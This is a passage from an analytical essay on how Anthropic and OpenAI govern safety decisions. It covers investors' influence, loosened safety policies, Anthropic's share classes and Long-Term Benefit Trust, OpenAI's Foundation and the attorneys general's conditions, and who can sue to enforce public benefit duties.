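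Anthropic gave up a principle about whom it would enrich, but there is no public evidence that it changed its models or safety rules in return. Competition was enough reason to give up the principle, even without pressure from an existing investor, because rivals were already raising money in the region and Anthropic had far less cash in 2025 than it has now. Amodei would presumably have preferred the same money from a pension fund if it had been available.

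### Changes to safety policies

Both labs publish rules about which safeguards a model needs before they train or release it, and both have loosened them. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The company's reason was competition. If only one lab kept strict rules, it would lose customers without making its rival's model any safer. But every lab can reason this way, so the least careful one sets the standard for all.

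Anthropic narrowed one of its security requirements in May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Time magazine reported a larger change in February 2026, when a new version of the company's safety policy dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors went ahead. Anthropic instead offered regular public reports on risk and a published plan for improving its safeguards.

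Anthropic made this change in the same week that it was refusing the Pentagon's terms. The two decisions can be reconciled, because a company can care about its mission and still reject the commitment that might harm its business most. Anthropic's limits on military use lost it one contract and put others at risk, while a strict rule on training could have stopped it from competing at all.

Neither company mentioned investors in its explanation, and no published evidence shows that an investor asked for these changes. OpenAI and Anthropic had different main backers at the time but gave much the same reason, which suggests that competition led to the changes. Investors may still have contributed indirectly, because both labs were raising money on the expectation of rapid growth.

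Labs have not loosened their rules steadily. OpenAI began to rewrite its rules again in August 2026, this time because Astra's hacking ability was close to the critical level. By November, Anthropic was voluntarily delaying a training run, nine months after it dropped the promise that might have required the delay.

### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

Amodei has often said that Anthropic's principles have hurt it commercially. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that it had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the mission.

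Anthropic took a different tone in the October filing for its flotation. Mowshowitz thought the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness "to pay real costs for safety". In his view, it wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

This could mean that Anthropic was giving more priority to its new shareholders, or only that its lawyers wrote for a different audience. The delay five weeks later favours the second explanation, because Mowshowitz understood the filing to rule out slowing down alone, and Anthropic then did so, if only a little. Mowshowitz (2026) gave a mixed verdict on the company's record in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that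 outsiders can't easily see.

### Investors who favour caution

Not all investors press for speed, and some see a lab's principles as part of what makes its shares valuable. The OpenAI investor who spoke to Curi favoured safety as a way to keep researchers. Some of Anthropic's investors reasoned the same way in March when they accepted that Amodei could not be seen to surrender to the Pentagon.

In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely postponed its planned erotic version of ChatGPT after objections from staff and investors, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). Its age checks made too many errors, and advisers warned that the chatbot could become a "suicide coach". The site, a small news outlet that has since closed, also reported that the decision fitted a wider move away from consumer products. If the account is right,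 this is the only one of these cases in which investors are known to have helped stop a product on safety grounds. Investors have less reason to object to a more capable model, because its risks may take years to appear and fall mostly on other people, whereas an erotic chatbot could embarrass a company's shareholders within days of its launch.

### What the decisions have in common

| Decision | What the lab gave up | What investors wanted | Other likely reasons |
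|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic seeks Gulf investment, July 2025 | A principle about whom it enriches | No known pressure from existing investors | Competition for capital |
| OpenAI and Anthropic loosen safety policies, 2025–26 | Promises that could have delayed their models | Unknown | Competition |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, early 2026 | A $200 million contract, with far more at risk | A settlement | Support from staff and customers |
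| OpenAI postpones its erotic chatbot, March 2026 | Revenue from a new product | Caution, according to one report | Faulty age checks and a change of strategy |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A few weeks of selling a better model | Unknown | An unreliable product and political scrutiny |
| Anthropic delays training and pauses releases, November 2026 | At least six weeks on its next model, and some sales | Unknown, though the shares rose | Public criticism |

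Both labs have accepted moderate costs for safety or principle, but both have avoided commitments that could have weakened their competitive position. Competition explains this pattern better than orders from investors do. The pattern also counts against the strongest version of amoral drift, in which a lab would choose income every time. But neither lab was short of cash when it made its cautious decisions in 2026, and in none of these cases did a lab oppose a supplier's demand. It remains unknown how either lab would respond if Amazon or Microsoft made a demand it opposed during a cash shortage.

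The list is also biased, because companies choose what to publicise. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay of more than 4,000 words that also set out the laws he wanted, but his Gulf memo became public through a leak. A lab that shortens a safety test to meet a deadline has no reason to tell anyone. Some cautious decisions stay hidden too. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, and labs may have abandoned other models without disclosing it.

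A complete log of one lab's release decisions, including the routine ones, would be more informative than a few famous cases. It would record the test results, who wanted to delay and who made the final decision. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. If these evaluators can see such records and publish their findings, they could report how often the lab overrules its safety team.

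## The legal structures meant to protect a lab's mission

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to delay models in 2026, but their current managers could choose differently next year. Each lab has a legal structure intended to hold it to its mission when investors, founders or later managers want something else. Anthropic's is easier to examine because the company had to describe it to people buying its shares.

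### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's governance "novel". The company has five classes of shares, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the final prospectus divides the votes among them.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
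| F (the founder share) | A company that seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few specified matters |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the three directors that the trust doesn't choose. The trust's share isn't counted in that vote, so the two powers can't be added as percentages of one vote.

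The legal exception for Class N is narrow. Delaware law generally lets a class of shareholders vote on company charter changes that would damage the rights of their own shares. Amazon and Google could use that vote to defend the value of their holdings, but not to choose a director.

Employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a competitor, according to Rijo, so a researcher who moves to OpenAI can't keep a say in Anthropic's affairs. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann is not a member of the founders' group, although the company says it is still fair to call him a co-founder.

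### How the general vote works

If every holder of Class A shares supported a proposal and the founders opposed it, the proposal would fail by 49.9% to 50.1%. Anthropic warns buyers that they generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

The founders must first agree among themselves. If most of them can't, the founder share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. So if Class A holders support a proposal by 60 to 40, the result is:

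For: (0.6 × 49.9) + (0.6 × 50.1) = 29.94 + 30.06 = 60%

Against: (0.4 × 49.9) + (0.4 × 50.1) = 19.96 + 20.04 = 40%

The Class A holders then decide the matter. A majority of the seven founders is four, so a three-to-three split with one abstention would give outsiders the decision. The founders therefore have a good reason to settle their differences in private.

The founders keep this power however few ordinary shares they own. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% of the company. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that they sold 23.65 million shares in the flotation, for almost $2 billion at the offer price. The sale did not reduce the 50.1%. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements that the charities cannot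 revoke.

Separating voting power from financial stakes helps protect the mission, because founders can sell or donate shares without giving up control. But the founders would then bear only a small part of the financial loss from their own bad decisions.

### Who can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive

The board can dismiss Amodei, which takes four of seven votes when every seat is filled. The trust elects four directors and can remove them, so it could in principle bring about his dismissal against the wishes of the founders and every investor. The trustees can't dismiss him themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the October filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy.

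The trust fills four board seats, a majority, but Zinner's diagram of the board shows that filling one of them requires additional approval. If whoever gives that approval can refuse candidates for any reason, the trust can freely fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

An empty seat has the same effect. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, left the board in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three chosen by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi).

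Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei could have decided an ordinary vote that split the board three to three. He could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but the trust's directors would still have needed a fourth vote to remove him. For more than four months, the trust was entitled to a majority of the board but did not have one. During that time, Anthropic was preparing the share that gave its founders their voting majority.

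### Who chooses the trustees

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. A majority could therefore replace a frequent dissenter with someone more agreeable within a year.

The trustees must tell the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint a new trustee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally expects independent directors to do this job, but it exempts a company whose board one shareholder controls. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a senior manager to sit on the committee and hear about new trustees before they join. Managers can then make their opinion known, though the notice gives them no veto.

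Trustees own no Anthropic shares, according to Anthropic (2026), so they are not "superstakeholders" with a reason to favour growth.

The trustees' independence from management is less certain. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. In August he left it to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. There is no sign that Cuéllar did Anthropic any favours as a trustee, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to antagonise the people who would offer it. Requiring trustees to wait some years before joining the company would reduce that risk.

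### How the trust can be changed or overruled

Anthropic built a shareholder override into its Long-Term Benefit Trust from the start. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes several ways to amend the trust, one of which let a large enough majority of shareholders act without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. The shareholder majority required for an override would rise as the trust gained power over the board.

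Critics thought this might be a fatal weakness. Stein-Perlman (2024) argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders might be able to overrule the trust, and that outsiders couldn't judge how easily because Anthropic had not published the thresholds. The obvious worry was that Amazon and Google, which held large stakes, might supply much of the necessary majority.

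The charter that loops examined contained no override, and converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent, so any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed rules. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement by filing them with its registration statement.

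Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That presumably explains why employees have a class of shares with votes on only a few matters. The people the trust is supposed to supervise may therefore be able to overrule it, whereas Amazon and Google are poorly placed to do so because they hold non-voting shares.

There are respectable reasons for this choice. Four or five trustees who appoint one another could become eccentric or careless, and somebody needs the power to correct them. Employees know the company well, and many joined because of its mission. Still, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power OpenAI's staff used to bring back Sam Altman in 2023.

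### What happens when the founders leave

The founder share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, each departure leaves fewer people in control of the 50.1%. If only three founders remained, any two of them, possibly the Amodei siblings, would be a majority and could cast all of it.

After the share lapses, Class A holders control the whole general vote and elect three directors. The trust still elects the other four, and its power does not expire. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it slows shareholders who want to replace directors. An investor might have to win votes at several annual meetings, and would still gain at most three seats.

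Non-voting shares matter more at that point. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, with a vote, when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Suppose that one investor bought the entire stakes of Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%). The buyer would own 28% of the company and at least 28% of the Class A shares. While the founder share exists, that is worth about 14% of the general vote:

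0.28 × 49.9% ≈ 14%

Once the founder share lapses, the same holding carries at least 28% of the vote, which is often enough to win a contested election at a company where many small shareholders don't vote. Amazon and Google would themselves gain only the sale price, and even a buyer who won every public seat would share the board with the trust's four directors.

The trustees therefore become the most powerful people in Anthropic's structure just as the founders leave. The company has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. The company's directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

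### OpenAI's Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's current structure dates from October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint all of the company's directors and remove any of them, which are broader powers than Anthropic's trust has.

The weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. At the time of the restructuring, Altman and every other Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee. A Foundation director who thought the company's board was failing would mostly be judging themselves and their colleagues.

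OpenAI needed to satisfy two state officials before it could restructure, because attorneys general protect the assets of charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, published a statement that she did not object. Rob Bonta of California, where it is based, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The main conditions were:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
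- The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards, and can stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Kolter may not join the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receive the information that its directors get.
- Within a year, the Foundation needed at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

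OpenAI's safety condition is stricter than anything in ordinary public benefit law, which requires Anthropic's directors to balance the mission against profit. OpenAI's safety committee can also stop a launch directly, whereas Anthropic's trust would have to act through the directors it elects. Judged on legal wording alone, OpenAI would be better protected against an unsafe release.

These protections depend heavily on what counts as a safety question. Skipping a test obviously counts, but launching every six weeks looks like a commercial decision, even though it may leave too little time for testing, as David Robinson complained when he left OpenAI. The one-year deadline for separating the boards passed in October 2026, and requiring at least two outsiders still allows everyone else to sit on both boards.

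There was no known change to the Foundation's right to appoint the board in the arrangement's first year. New investors in 2026 acquired large stakes but no power to choose directors. Elon Musk's lawsuit, which could have undone the for-profit structure, failed in May, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he planned to appeal. The next test is likely to be OpenAI's initial public offering. If the company creates new classes of shares for it, the attorneys general should receive advance notice of any significant change.

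Outsiders have not seen the safety committee use its veto. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems explained the decision, and published accounts attributed it to the company's own staff. The committee may have been involved, or it may not have needed to act.

### How xAI gave up its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission. In February 2026 xAI merged with SpaceX.

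Musk controlled xAI, and it had no trust or foundation that could object, so the legal status alone offered very little protection. Delaware law isn't much harder to satisfy. Since 2020, a public benefit corporation there has needed only its board's approval and a simple majority of shareholder votes to become an ordinary company, unless its charter requires more. Anthropic's founders have that majority, so the main obstacle on the board would be the directors the trust elects.

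### If an investor makes a demand

If Amazon wanted Anthropic to release a model that Anthropic's safety team wanted to withhold, Amazon couldn't elect a friendlier director or dismiss Amodei, because it has no votes. Public shareholders who agreed with Amazon would lose the general vote as long as four founders voted together. Even if the founders deadlocked, shareholders could win only the general vote and the three board seats it decides.

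At OpenAI, Microsoft would have to persuade the Foundation's directors, who have no legal duty to it. If the directors treated the release as a safety question, they would have to ignore the effect on Microsoft's shares, and the safety committee could stop the release even if the directors disagreed.

Both structures are strong here, and much stronger than anything at Google DeepMind. DeepMind's founders were promised an ethics board, but outsiders could never check it. But neither trustees nor a safety committee can replace compute that a supplier is slow to deliver. An investor could also win by persuading the chief executive, who would then present the release to the board as his own idea.

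### If a founder has a change of mind

If Amodei alone lost interest in safety, Anthropic would be fairly well protected. The other founders could outvote him in their group, and the trust's directors could dismiss him. Having seven founders helps, provided some of them are willing to oppose the chief executive they have worked with since 2021.

A shift among most of the founders is much more dangerous. They would keep the general vote and three directors. The trust's directors could still dismiss Amodei, but if Mowshowitz is right, the founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. The outcome would depend on the employees, many of whom own shares that might be worth less if the company slowed down. But Anthropic's employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, so the founders couldn't count on their support.

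Altman faces fewer obstacles to changing OpenAI's direction, even though he has no special voting share. He is one director among several on both boards, and the Foundation could remove him, but those directors know what happened to the board that removed him in 2023. The safety committee is a more practical check because it can stop a release without removing anyone. It has less control over changes that don't involve a release. For example, OpenAI could again give a safety team less compute than it promised, since none of the attorneys general's main conditions sets a minimum for safety research.

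### If a successor has other aims

An outsider who replaced Amodei as chief executive would start in a weaker position than his. They would not belong to the founders' group and would need its members' support to win a general vote. The trust's directors would have the majority needed to choose that person and could dismiss them later. As long as at least three founders stay in the group, two separate bodies at Anthropic could resist a successor who wanted to abandon the mission.

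That protection weakens over the decades. The founder share eventually lapses, leaving trustees chosen by a succession of earlier trustees. Each group may pick successors slightly more comfortable with the company than they are, without anyone intending to change its purpose. The long survival of Denmark's foundation-owned companies doesn't rule out this kind of drift.

OpenAI faces the same difficulty sooner, because no group of co-founders with a voting majority backs Altman. His successor would answer to whichever directors the Foundation had at the time. Those directors choose their own replacements, and the attorneys general are the only outside check. Both attorneys general are elected politicians, and a future one may be less interested in AI or more eager to please a large local employer.

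### What the trust is known to have done

The trust's public record consists mainly of appointments. It elected Kreps to the board in 2024, Hastings in 2025, and Liddell and Narasimhan in 2026. It also filled three vacancies among its own trustees in 2026, appointing Cuéllar in January, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke in July, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October.

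The trust receives advance notice of certain decisions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares to someone else. The trustees can then ask the directors they elected to intervene. They also advise Anthropic's leaders, and they wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director, stopped a release or openly opposed the founders. It had an opportunity in February 2026, when Anthropic loosened its safety policy, but no trustee objected publicly.

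This silence is hard to interpret. From outside, trustees who did their job well by privately talking managers out of a bad idea would look the same as trustees who agreed with everything. The five-month delay in replacing Kreps is more informative, because filling a board seat is the one thing the trust unquestionably has the power to do. It may have been looking for an unusually good candidate, but a trust that took its majority seriously would have had good reason to hurry before a flotation.

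### Whether the trust is too weak or too strong

Stein-Perlman and others worried that investors could overrule the trust, while Fried and Reiter, the law scholars who compared the labs with Ben & Jerry's, worried that its directors could overrule investors. Gioino (2026) wrote in Fortune that, of the three companies that had tried such guardians, one had ended in "spectacular failure" and another, OpenAI, had "already melted down once".

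Defenders of the trust had a fair answer to Stein-Perlman in 2024, that the trust's power was limited but real. Shareholders would have to assemble a large majority in public to overturn a body created for humanity's benefit, and doing so would damage their reputations. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, also expressed less concern about one suspected loophole, the right of some shareholders to enforce the trust agreement in court. An adviser had said that this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke their own rules.

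The flotation has made the original worry about Amazon and Google less serious. Fried and Reiter are right that Anthropic's investors have little control, but buyers knew this and paid $83 a share anyway. Shareholders with little control aren't unusual in the industry. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

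Criticism of the trustees' backgrounds is better founded. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. They, Bernanke and Stubbs are all accomplished, but none of the four built a career in AI safety. The original trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who left in April 2024. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

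The usual reply is that trustees choose directors and don't review models, so judgement and independence matter more than technical knowledge. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". The reply is partly right, since specialists can advise trustees, and a trust full of AI researchers might share the industry's assumptions. But the directors need technical knowledge too, and in October 2026 the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. If neither the trustees nor the directors can tell whether a reassuring safety report is sound, they will depend on the managers who wrote it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the trust would have formal authority and the managers real authority. OpenAI is better placed in this respect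 because a machine learning researcher chairs its safety committee. The quickest improvement at Anthropic would be to give the vacant fifth trustee's seat to an AI safety expert with no ties to the company.

Popular AI raises the other main objection, that a handful of founders now have great power over a technology that affects everyone. Anthropic answers that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true today, but any founder with a controlling share would say the same, and outsiders have no way to remove the founders if it stops being true.

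### Who can enforce a public benefit duty in court

Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over a public benefit corporation's failure to balance profit with its public purpose. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Before the flotation, 2% of Anthropic would have been worth about $28 billion at the offer price, which only the largest investors could reach. Now the lower threshold applies:

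$2,000,000 / $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

A modest pension fund or a wealthy individual could own that many shares, and several smaller shareholders can combine their holdings. OpenAI is not yet listed, so its shareholders still need the full 2%, which was worth about $17 billion at the early 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

A lawsuit against the directors would be very difficult to win. The law protects directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved their decision. Directors also owe no duty to people affected by the company merely because those people have an interest in its stated purpose. Delaware created this type of company in 2013, and its courts have hardly tested the balancing duty since.

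The shareholders who can sue also tend to have the most interest in profit. Amazon and Google own far more than the minimum stake required to sue, and the duty to balance includes shareholders' financial interests. An investor could therefore use the same law to argue that Anthropic had given too much weight to safety. The trust probably would not qualify to sue, because it owns one share with no economic value, so it would have to rely on its directors.

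OpenAI has a more credible enforcer than Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California can investigate it and go to court if it misuses its assets or breaks the terms it agreed with them. They don't need to own shares or show that they lost money. Anthropic's trust is not a charity, and nobody in government supervises it in the same way. The company and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's rules, but the trust was designed to restrain them.

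Members of the public have no such right at either lab. A person injured by an AI model may be able to sue for the injury, but cannot ask a court to decide whether the directors gave enough weight to humanity's interests when they released the model.
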